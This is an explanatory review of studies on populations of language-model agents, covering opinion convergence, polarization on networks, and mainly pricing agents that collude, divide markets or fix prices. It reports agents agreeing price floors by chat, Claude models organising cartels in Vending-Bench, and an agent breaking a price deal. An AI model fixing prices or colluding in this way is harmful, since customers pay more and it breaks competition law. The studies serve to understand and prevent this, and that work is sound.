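Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their bias toward the first opinion. With no bias, a small lead m becomes a lead of about βm, so the lead grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if β is below 1. In the earlier experiment, β fell as groups grew, which explains why large groups stopped agreeing.

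When agents are biased toward one opinion, the population can still get stuck on the one they like less. In an illustration with β = 2, every agent starts with the second opinion.

| Bias toward the first opinion (h) | Chance of choosing it at an even split | Chance of choosing it against a unanimous majority | Share holding it in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 4% | About 6% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 8% | Over 99% |

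When β = 2, nearly all agents change sides if the bias is above about 0.27, because each defection makes the next more likely. With a smaller bias, too few agents defect to start a wider shift.

In populations of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B, the starting split affected the outcome for some pairs of opinions but not others. Agents choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved toward the first from an even split, but when 90% of them started with the second, almost every run stayed there. Populations choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels ended up with renewable energy from any start. The researchers estimate that populations could get stuck on the starting majority's opinion for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

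A temporary intervention can have a lasting effect in a population like this. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones on the gender question, then removed them, and the population kept the opinion the stubborn agents had brought. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The agents had no memory, but each one still saw the others' current choices, which preserved the result. The researchers warn that "small numbers" of hostile agents could do this, but in their example the stubborn agents made up 41% of the combined population.

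### Opinions on networks

On social networks, agents hear from only some members of the population. In 2024, Chuang and colleagues found that networks of language-model agents drifted toward consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's existing view, according to Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026) in *Agent-based Modeling*.

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, let agents form their own links and got a different result. In their main simulations, 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discussed party allegiance, gun control or abortion. Each agent wrote reasons for its opinion, tried to persuade another agent, and updated its opinion after reading messages from its contacts. It could also choose whether to stay in contact with a partner. At the start, 40% of agents were neutral.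 By the end, that share was 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the rest had split into left-leaning and right-leaning camps. At that point, between 48.5% and 88.3% of interactions, depending on the issue, were between agents in the same camp.

When the researchers replaced the self-formed links with random or fixed ones, one camp came to dominate. This is the best evidence that the agents' choice of contacts kept the two camps apart. Agents in a minority can hear mostly from one another when they form their own links, but random links keep exposing them to the majority's arguments.

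The left-leaning camp was larger at first because right-leaning agents sometimes wrote messages, or reported opinions, that contradicted their stated position. Once agents had to check their text for consistency, the camps were about equal. The model's political bias therefore seems to have affected the size of each camp more than whether two camps formed. The design still encouraged division, since agents had instructions to persuade others and to justify the opinion they already held.

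Piao and colleagues also tried to reduce polarization once it had developed. Telling agents to be open-minded lowered it by 11.8%, adding influential neutral agents by 8.8%, and letting agents hear only from moderate opponents by about 2%. However, they measured polarization as the average distance from neutral, so a population that unanimously held one extreme view would get the highest possible score. The reductions therefore show that opinions became milder, but not that the camps moved closer together. The significance tests also compare successive steps of the same simulations, which are not independent observations.

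### What rewiring adds

Jiang and colleagues studied networks that change as opinions change. They gave 50 agents positions between −1 and 1, taken from real Reddit comments on gun control or abortion. After every round, each agent dropped all its links and connected to the five others whose stated opinions were closest to its own original position. Some agents were copies of Phi-4 that exchanged arguments. Others followed a formula that averages an agent's original position s with its neighbours' opinions:

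new opinion = (neighbours' average + ρs) / (1 + ρ)

The number ρ measures an agent's stubbornness. With ρ = 0.5, an agent whose initial opinion was 0.8 and whose neighbours average 0.2 will state an opinion of 0.4.

After the first exchange, opinions moved toward the middle both in populations that followed the formula and in populations of language models, with a variance of about 0.25. Rewiring then connected agents to others near their original positions, which pulled opinions apart again. The variance rose to 0.60 in the formula populations but only to 0.30 in the language-model populations, because the language models moved only part of the way back to their original positions.

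Jiang and colleagues found that tightly connected clusters formed whatever network the agents began with, and they conclude that the rewiring rule causes echo chambers. The rule erases the starting network after one round, so that network could hardly have mattered. The rule also links every agent to its five nearest neighbours, which would create clusters even if no agent ever changed its opinion. Jiang's experiment has no version without rewiring, so Piao's comparison with random and fixed links is better evidence of the effect of choosing one's contacts.

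Jiang and colleagues measured how agents came to agree by assigning a penalty to every disagreement between neighbours and every departure from an agent's original position. For populations of language models, the total penalty was 5.56 times the lowest possible on the same network, compared with 1.14 times for populations following the formula. About half of the difference came from agents leaving their original positions.

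A change of mind adds to this cost even when a good argument caused it, and the language models were not told to minimise the cost. Some of the difference may also be measurement error, because another model converted the agents' text into numbers. Still, the result shows that a population can look less divided because its members have moved away from their own views, as agents in small groups do when they conform.

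### One echo chamber, several or none

Agents in a population can all agree because they share a bias or because they reinforce one another's view, as in an echo chamber. Gemma's agents agreed on renewable energy whatever opinions they started with, because of their bias. On gender, they could agree on either side, depending on which opinion was common at the start. Running a population from opposite starting majorities can therefore distinguish the two causes. If the outcome follows the starting majority, the population is an echo chamber.

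Several echo chambers can last when agents choose contacts similar to themselves and seldom hear from anyone else. If the agents start meeting at random instead, one camp may absorb the others, so mixing a divided population can produce a single echo chamber rather than a more balanced debate. No echo chamber forms when agents follow the majority too weakly for a lead to grow, as happened in De Marzo's largest groups. Following the majority this weakly keeps a population from getting locked into a bad choice, but also from agreeing on a good one.

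Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed a year of activity on Chirper.ai, a social network for language-model agents, with 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents. They found that similar agents tended to connect and that agents influenced one another, as people do. It is harder on a live platform than in a simulation to tell whether agents resemble their contacts because they chose similar ones or because they became more alike afterwards. In a simulation, researchers can separate these causes by fixing the links or randomising the starting opinions.

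## Do pricing agents collude without being told to?

Two sellers can settle on a price without exchanging a message, much as agents in the naming game settle on a word, but customers have to pay that price. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is higher than independent competition would produce. Such a price doesn't prove collusion. Tacitly colluding sellers keep prices high because each expects the other to retaliate if it cuts its price, but sellers that have misjudged their market can charge the same price without expecting any such response.

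### A market with two sellers

Suppose two sellers make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit. A seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells 10 − 2p + q units, so its profit is

(p − 1)(10 − 2p + q)

If the other seller charges q, a seller earns the most by charging p = (12 + q) / 4. When both sellers follow this rule, both charge 4, which is the Nash equilibrium and the competitive price. If they instead chose a common price to maximise their joint profit, they would charge 5.5.

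| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

A seller that undercuts to 4 earns 22.5 once. If the rival responds by charging 4 forever, the seller then earns 18 per round instead of 20.25. The threshold formula for repeated games gives (22.5 − 20.25) / (22.5 − 18) = 0.5, so this cut doesn't pay if the discount factor is at least 0.5. (The most profitable cut is to 4.375, which earns 22.78 and raises the threshold to about 0.53.)

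Sellers that care only about the current round will also answer a price cut with a price cut. The best reply to a price of 5.5 is 4.375, the best reply to that is about 4.09, and the next is about 4.02. Each reply lowers the price by a quarter of the rival's reduction, so a response in this market counts as punishment only if it is a larger cut than that.

### Two sellers running on GPT-4

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran a market of this kind in runs of 300 rounds, with a separate agent setting each seller's price. In every round, an agent reads its unit cost, a price above which nobody will buy, and up to 100 rounds of history. The history contains both sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profits. The agent also reads two short files it wrote in the previous round, one of plans and one of insights. It then writes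 down its observations, updates the files and sets a price. Agents don't know the demand formula or whether the rival is a computer, and they can't send messages.

The researchers compared two prompts, which we call the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. Both make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore different strategies. The profit prompt adds that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt suggests trying "risky or aggressive options" to gather data and mentions that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

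In 21 runs with each prompt, prices and profits ended above the competitive level. The profit prompt led to much higher prices than the undercutting prompt, sometimes even above the joint-profit price, and to profits close to the maximum. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds, including a February 2026 replication with GPT-5.2, which also had 21 runs.

| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
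| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Joint-profit benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 |

The GPT-5.2 agents earned less than their average price of 1.79 suggests. If both sellers had charged that price throughout, each would have earned about 32.5. They earned 27.2, so prices must have differed widely between sellers, runs or rounds.

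Prompt wording also mattered in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. In equilibrium, both bid the item's full value and earn nothing. Agents told that higher bids win more often came close to this, earning an average of 0.6% of the item's value per round. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5%. Under perfect collusion, both would bid almost nothing and each would earn 50%.

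### Replacing an agent's plans

An agent's plans file is part of the feedback loop because the agent reads it before setting the next price. Fish and colleagues print one history from an agent with a slightly different prompt. In it, the two sellers charged 2.15 and 2.00 in round 6, 1.95 and 1.90 in round 7, 1.85 each in round 8 and 1.80 each in round 9. For round 10, the agent planned to keep its price slightly below the competitor's.

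To test whether such text affects prices, the researchers developed a method they call implantation. They reset a finished run to just before a given round, replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. They did this for both agents in rounds 2 to 13 of all 42 runs.

Three of the sentences were warnings against price wars, such as "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices". Across 3,024 choices, these sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices. Four other sentences with advice to undercut lowered the price by 0.038 across 4,032 choices.

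The researchers erased the insights in both experiments, and prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered, not just the erasure. This is better evidence than the unaltered rationales in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments.

It is less clear how much worry about price wars contributed to the high prices in the original runs. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, though 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers also implanted their sentences near the start of the runs, whereas the reported prices come from the end.

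The warnings raised prices by 0.058 in runs with the undercutting prompt but only 0.020 in runs with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they didn't write about them. These agents' prices may also have had less room to rise because they were already high.

### Reward and punishment in the price record

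Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the prices themselves. They fitted the equation

price now = constant + b × own last price + c × rival's last price

A positive c means that an agent tends to raise or lower its price after its rival does the same. A positive b means that the change persists for some rounds. With the profit prompt, b was 0.48 and c was 0.10. With the undercutting prompt, b was 0.28 and c was 0.02, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that the agents' behavior was consistent with a strategy of rewards and punishments, and that these were stronger where prices were higher.

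But sellers with no such scheme produce the same pattern. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) calculate that, at prices between the two benchmarks, a seller in this market maximising only its current profit would cut its price by 0.36 to 0.44 for every 1 its rival cuts. That is several times the 0.10 that Fish and colleagues measured. Tran and Yu also told agents running on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to consider only the current round, and still found a c of 0.21.

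The small coefficients don't rule out punishment either. Agents that experiment with prices add random variation, which can hide a response, and a rival that never cuts its price gives an agent nothing to punish. The regression therefore can't show whether these agents were colluding.

### Forcing a price cut

To test whether the agents punish price cuts, Tran and Yu copied a running market, including both agents' histories and notes, and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round. Both versions then continued with the same random seeds, so any systematic difference between them would come from the cut. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next round has fully matched the cut.

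With the profit prompt from Fish and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lowered its price by about 101% of its rival's cut, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have lowered it by 37% of the cut. GPT-5.2 responded less strongly when the prompt said that only the current round counted, which is good evidence that its response depended on future rounds.

However, only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached prices like a cartel's. One settled above the joint-profit price, one had very unequal prices, two settled at low prices, and in two the prices were still falling when play stopped at round 100. The average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the longer runs by Fish and colleagues, it was 1.22 times the competitive level. Eight sessions are too few to tell whether the extra rounds made a difference.

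GPT-5.2 was the only prompted pricing agent that punished a rival's price cut. The gpt-oss-20b agents lowered their prices by just 23% of a rival's cut and priced near the competitive level. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some other open models did so in up to 16% of theirs but never retaliated. Implantation showed that an agent's plans can affect its prices, but an agent that writes that it is worried about price wars wouldn't necessarily fight one.

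Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for profit in games against scripted rivals. One rival copied the agent's last price. Another kept undercutting the agent unless a price war made the rival stop. When copies of the trained agents played each other, training against either rival could lead to a price of 2, twice the unit cost, and profits about 1.5 times the competitive level.

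The two groups of agents looked equally collusive in their prices and profits, but they responded differently to a forced price cut. The agents trained against the copying rival had learned not to start a price war, but they ignored the cut, so cutting was profitable. The agents trained against the undercutting rival had learned to match it. In four of the nine training runs, this made a 10% cut unprofitable when two copies of the same agent played each other.

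Even the second kind of cartel was fragile, because price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them. This was partly because the agents were charging more than the price that maximized their joint profit, but matching is a weak deterrent to small cuts anyway. Suppose a seller in the worked market charges 5.5, has a discount factor of 0.9, and faces a rival that copies its last price. If the seller charges 5.4 for one round and then returns to 5.5, it gains 0.43 immediately and loses 0.41 in the next round, after discounting. If it charges 4 instead, it gains 2.25 and loses about 6.1.

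Forcing one seller to cut its price doesn't always show whether its rivals punish price cuts. Much of the earlier research on pricing algorithms used Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes a dispute over whether such programs punish at all. Rivals may respond to a cut, and the cut may lose money, even when their strategies are neither an equilibrium nor a scheme of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu's own Q-learning sellers lowered their prices after a rival's increase as well as after a cut, so they were responding to any departure from the usual price. To establish an agent's strategy, researchers would need to test cuts and increases of many sizes.

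### Mistakes that look like a cartel

Some of the high prices were clearly mistakes. When GPT-4 agents charged more than the price that maximizes joint profit, together they earned less than a perfect cartel would have.

Fish and colleagues first tested whether each model could set prices competently by giving it a market to itself. In all three runs, GPT-4 found a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds, and it then earned 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of the remaining rounds. None of the other four models converged on the right price. Demand stayed the same in this test, which made it easier than pricing against a rival whose price changes keep shifting demand.

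The researchers also checked whether agents with the profit prompt charged more because they didn't know that lower prices attract customers. When asked directly, agents with either prompt answered correctly 20 times out of 20.

Another test added an instruction that earlier profit was better than later profit, which should weaken any collusion that rests on the threat of punishment. Adding it to a version of the undercutting prompt changed the average price only from 1.689 to 1.685. This is some evidence against calculated collusion, but the instruction didn't specify how much less later profit was worth, so agents could still have valued it enough for the threat of punishment to sustain collusion. The agents' plans were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, so the instruction may have drawn their attention to the future even though it was meant to make them value it less.

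Tran and Yu found stronger evidence of mistakes by changing the currency unit so that every amount of money was ten times larger, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the joint-profit price, agents running on Qwen3-8B averaged 1.86 before the change and 0.98 after it. The second average looks like a nearly perfect cartel, but no cartel strategy would depend on the currency unit. Positions on the scale changed for six of the seven model settings that the researchers tested this way with their own prompt. The size of the numbers the agents read seems to have influenced their prices.

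The same problem appeared in a simulated asset market, where two informed traders can collude by trading less aggressively than they would in competition. Models without reasoning hardly changed the size of their orders in a deeper market, where a given order moves the price less. The same pair of Qwen3-8B traders therefore looked highly competitive in a shallow market and more restrained than a cartel in a deep one. GPT-5.5, with reasoning, traded almost exactly at the competitive equilibrium in both. When Tran and Yu forced one trader to be more aggressive, they found no sign that agents punished it without being told to.

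So poor optimisation explains many of the cartel-like results with weaker models, but not why GPT-5.2 fully matched price cuts and stopped doing so when future profits didn't count.

### Dividing the market

Firms can also avoid competing by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* by Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), two copies of a model each ran a firm that could produce two goods. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. Firm 1 could make good A for 40 and good B for 50, and firm 2 had the opposite costs. The agents couldn't communicate. They saw the last 15 rounds and kept plans and insights much like those in the pricing experiment.

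In the competitive equilibrium, both firms sell both goods at about 63, and each earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead sells only the good it makes more cheaply, and sets its output as a monopolist would, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm could then sell 20 units in the other market and earn an extra 200 in that round. By the threshold formula, the prospect of returning to competition deters this if the discount factor is at least 0.36.

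A later version of the paper includes a 50-round run with GPT-4.1 in which the firms divided the markets completely. Consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, fell to 73% of its competitive level, compared with 67% under full monopoly. Specialising is partly efficient because each firm has a cost advantage in one good. But the firms also divided the markets when that advantage was only 1, so efficiency can't be the main reason.

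Firms that left a market never returned, even though returning would have been profitable at first. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation, but an agent that repeats whatever has been profitable would also stay out. Forcing one firm to re-enter in a copy of the market, as Tran and Yu did with price cuts, would show whether the other firm retaliates.

The agents may also have been reproducing strategies from their training data, which probably includes textbook treatments of competition between two firms and papers on pricing algorithms. Lin and colleagues chose the two-good version partly because few public texts discuss it, which makes a memorised solution less likely. However, writing about competition law often discusses the general idea of dividing a market, so the agents could still have drawn on that. *Institutional AI* (2026) later chose the same setting to replicate.

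Fish and colleagues accept that texts about competition law may be influencing pricing agents. They argue that this would make the problem worse, because each new case adds to the material that later models learn from. Whether a model worked out a punishment strategy or copied it from a textbook makes no difference to customers. It matters more for predicting what the model will do, since a strategy learned by rote might not appear in a market that looks unfamiliar.

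### Price floors agreed by chat

Agents that can talk don't need to infer a rival's intentions from its prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* put three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, in an eight-round auction. Each agent's goal was to maximise its total profit. The prompt explained how to send messages but gave no reason to send any, and agents could stay silent.

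Sellers used the channel to agree on minimum prices and take turns winning trades. In one game, Grok 4 assigned the three sellers prices of 67, 68 and 68 for the next round. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 told the other sellers that they had pushed the clearing price from 66 to 83. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and rated the illegality of each agent's conduct out of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more was 75% for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek R1, 62% for o4-mini, 23% for GPT-4o and 19% for Grok 3 Beta.

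These figures are better evidence that agents proposed cartels than that the cartels worked. The score comes from another model's judgement, not from comparing prices with those in a silent market, and the judge was also one of the 13 models under test. The prompt described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm, with risk checks handled elsewhere, which may have discouraged agents from considering whether a plan was legal.

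When the experiment stopped sellers from messaging other sellers, some made deals with buyers instead. Trades cleared halfway between a buyer's bid and a seller's price, so DeepSeek R1 proposed that a buyer bid 50 while it asked for 14. They would trade at 32, and no competing seller was likely to ask for less than 14. The judge scored this game 10 out of 10. The deal shut out rivals, but it resembles an ordinary private sale, so it is a weaker example of collusion than a price floor among sellers.

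### Cartels among vending machines

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives agents a longer task with more freedom. According to Inc., a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, setting prices, choosing stock and negotiating with suppliers. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel in the Arena. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Opus recruited its rivals to charge agreed prices of $2.50 and $3.00, then remarked that its "pricing coordination worked". Futurism also calls the arrangement a cartel and says it raised the price of water to $3. Nobody had told Opus to fix prices, but the Vending-Bench prompt tells models to "do whatever it takes" to maximise their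 bank balance. The result shows what a model may do with very broad permission, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do with ordinary business instructions.

Later models also colluded. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in Vending-Bench Arena, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

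In July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street and emailed one another under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices once they learned that they would be competing, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and made it the cheapest seller.

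Some agents recognised these arrangements as collusion and refused. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a May 2026 post by Andon Labs, quotes Claude Opus 4.8 reasoning that raising prices together was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited ethics and integrity. Knowing what a cartel is can therefore lead a model to refuse to join one, as well as to propose one.

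## What weakens collusion among pricing agents?

The threat of retaliation keeps prices high only if sellers notice price cuts, can respond to them and care about the profit they would lose later. Removing any of these conditions should weaken tacit collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, worked out this logic for two sellers and then tested it on language-model agents.

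In this model, each seller chooses between a collusive price and the competitive one. Both start with the collusive price, and after any detected cut both charge the competitive price forever. This is grim trigger again, so collusion breaks down if either seller is too impatient, meaning that its discount factor is below the usual threshold, which is 0.5 in the example market from the previous section. The threshold is lower if the sellers collude on a lower price. At a price of 5 instead of 5.5, it is only one third.

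Now suppose the rival notices a cut only with probability ρ. Let C be a seller's profit per round while collusion lasts, D its profit in the round when it cuts its price, and N its profit under competition. The threshold becomes

(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

which in the example market simplifies to 1 / (1 + ρ). It is 0.5 if the rival notices every cut, 0.67 if it notices half of them and 0.91 if it notices one in ten. What restrains a seller is its rival's data, so when sellers have unequal data, the better-informed one has more reason to cheat.

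### Impatient and poorly informed sellers

Keppo and colleagues used essentially the same market as Fish and colleagues, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a joint-profit price of about 1.92. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each prompt included a discount factor (0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones), up to 100 rounds of history, and the agent's latest pricing plan. A run ended when prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The table shows averages over ten runs.

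| Pair of sellers | Rounds until the run ended | Price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both impatient | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Both patient | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one running on a smaller model | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |

An impatient agent ignores later retaliation, so a patient rival can't deter it from cutting its price. The two-seller model predicts fully competitive prices for such a pair, but in a typical run the patient agent settled at 1.65 and the impatient one at 1.60. Part of the gap between predicted and observed prices can arise without any threat of retaliation, because an impatient seller earns the most by answering a higher price with a higher price of its own. The impatient agent also seems to have charged too much, since its most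 profitable reply to 1.65 was about 1.55 under the demand formula.

Patience had a much clearer effect here than in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, perhaps because Keppo's prompt gave an exact discount factor.

In the pair with unequal data, one agent saw only its own prices, sales and profits. In a typical run it kept its price at 1.60, while the better-informed agent noticed this and settled at 1.55 to win more customers. The first agent did not retaliate. A more capable agent might have detected the cut from the same data, because demand had no random element and a drop in sales at an unchanged price could only mean that the rival had become cheaper. In the example market, sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could sustain collusion even if they noticed only 6% of cuts.

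Keppo and colleagues count stable, high prices as collusion because such prices harm customers whatever causes them. Unlike Tran and Yu, they never forced an agent to cut its price, so their results don't show whether even the patient pairs would have punished a cut.

### What each agent can see

The way a firm presents market data to its agent can matter as much as which data it provides. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) first gave pairs of agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash a full history of both sellers' prices. The agents charged about the price that maximizes their joint profit. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, and so did replacing the history with a summary. The excess fell to 13% of its maximum when the researchers made both changes, had the agents decide less often,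 and asked them for probabilities for a list of prices. Asking for probabilities had little effect on its own. Each version had five runs.

These changes work less well when only one seller makes them. In a second market, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that read full histories with one that read summaries. The cheapest seller won every customer, so competition should have pushed prices down to between 0.10, the unit cost, and about 0.13. Customers would pay at most 0.36. When both agents could see the other's prices, the one with full histories stayed at 0.36 and the one with summaries matched it or charged slightly less. The market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 rounds.

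When the second agent couldn't see its rival's prices, the average price fell to 0.26, still about twice the highest competitive price. The agent had learned from its own sales that customers would pay high prices. These were single runs, so the figures may depend heavily on chance.

Many sellers post their prices publicly, so they are hard to hide. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead give pricing agents delayed or summarised data. Regulators have already restricted information in ordinary markets. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a European case in which container shipping companies had to stop announcing non-binding future price increases.

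### More sellers

With more sellers in a market, a price cut draws customers from more rivals, so each seller is more tempted to cheat. Retaliation also becomes less precise, because a seller that lowers its price to punish one rival hurts all of them.

Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the two-seller competitive price of 1.47 with three patient sellers, 11% above it with four and 3% with five. They use that benchmark for every market, although the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The next table gives the benchmarks for each market, calculated from the study's demand formula.

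| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Joint-profit price | Above own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged the joint-profit price of 2.00, perhaps partly because a round number is easy to settle on. Four sellers priced about as far above their competitive price as two sellers did, but took 542 rounds to settle. Five sellers never settled. Their figure of 1.51 averages the lowest price on offer in round 1,000, so a typical seller charged more.

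The greater temptation to undercut doesn't fully explain why five sellers failed to settle. The discount factor needed to sustain the joint-profit price rises from about 0.39 with two sellers to 0.62 with five, still well below the agents' 0.95. The agents' explanations suggest they were unsure what the others would do. One planned to track every competitor to avoid "a race to the bottom".

Adding sellers doesn't always lower prices. In the market where the cheapest seller won every customer, Bichler and colleagues ran one game with three agents that read full histories and one with four. With three agents, the price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds. With four, it ended up at the 0.36 maximum.

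### Different models and algorithms

Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices. Both agents were patient and could see each other's prices, so either could detect and punish a cut. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the 32-billion-parameter model, which they call the leader, mostly kept its price steady, while the 14-billion-parameter follower experimented and eventually settled near that price. The leader finished at about 1.75 and the follower at about 1.80, so the follower tolerated a small, persistent undercut.

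A rival that used Q-learning was more disruptive. The Q-learning program's price jumped around, which made a deliberate price cut hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation. The program also didn't respond when the language-model agent kept its price high and steady. Prices did not settle in any of the 20 runs. In the final round, the lower of the two prices averaged 2% above the competitive level when the program had stopped learning and 8% above it when the program was still learning.

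Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different algorithms, but some algorithms are easy to coordinate with. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent with a simple rule that raised its price one step after a round with sales and lowered it one step after a round without any. The agent matched the rule's price from the third round. Each tie gave both sellers some customers, so the rule kept raising its price, and both sellers reached the maximum in round 21. When another algorithm stayed just below the agent's price, the agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19.

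Firms may also abandon this mix of algorithms on their own. Against four standard learning algorithms, a language-model agent that read summaries earned 71% to 72% of the profit, mostly by undercutting them. Customers benefited from the lower prices, but profits like these give rivals a reason to switch to language-model agents too.

### Telling agents not to collude

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 Mini, in five runs per version. Two patient agents charged 2.31 without the instruction and 1.04 with it, barely more than their unit cost of 1.

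The effect is large, but neither price makes good business sense. At 2.31, which is above the price that maximizes joint profit, two sellers would earn only about 7% more than under competition. At 1.04 they would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, so a firm would have little reason to keep the instruction. GPT-5 Mini also charged 1.05 when it was merely impatient, although an impatient seller should charge 1.47. The model seems to respond to instructions with extreme prices. The researchers add that an authority would find it hard to verify what a firm's prompt contains.

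A warning had a smaller effect on DeepSeek-V3.1. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment with that model and added a notice that the market was monitored. With the profit prompt, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With the undercutting prompt, the price rose from 1.40 to 1.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

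*Institutional AI* tested a longer written ban that explicitly covered collusion and dividing the market, using the market where two firms can each produce two goods. The share of runs that ended in severe market division fell only from 50% without the ban to 44% with it, with 90 runs in each condition. GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it, averaging 3.60 instead of 2.93 on a scale from 0 (no sign of division) to 4 (severe).

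It's unclear why the same model obeyed one ban and not the other. In a pricing game, an agent can comply just by charging less. In the two-good market, each firm makes one good more cheaply, and an agent may not recognise that specialising in that good amounts to dividing the market. The two bans were also worded differently.

### Making collusion unprofitable

Penalties don't rely on an agent's willingness to follow an instruction. Garra tested a simulated regulator that deducted an amount from each seller's profit in every round:

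profit the agent sees = actual profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

The chance of detection rose with the average price, and the overcharge built up while a seller's price stayed above the competitive level. The prompts never mentioned the regulator. In another version, a third seller entered the market and charged a random price near 1.47 each round. The table shows the results of seven runs per version with the profit prompt. In the third column, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the joint-profit price.

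| Remedy | Average price | Position on scale | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random competitor | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

Garra found no clear sign in the agents' plans that they knew about the regulator, so they were probably reacting to lower profits at high prices. A real authority would struggle to copy this penalty because the simulated regulator knew the exact competitive price and applied the penalty immediately. A court would have to estimate the overcharge and might award damages years later.

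The other sellers can't deter a randomly pricing competitor through retaliation or persuade it to join them. The competitor also takes customers, which lowers the competitive price to 1.38 even without any effect on collusion. The agents charged less than that, so the extra competition doesn't account for the whole drop. Garra describes all these effects as exploratory, because the experiment used one model and few runs.

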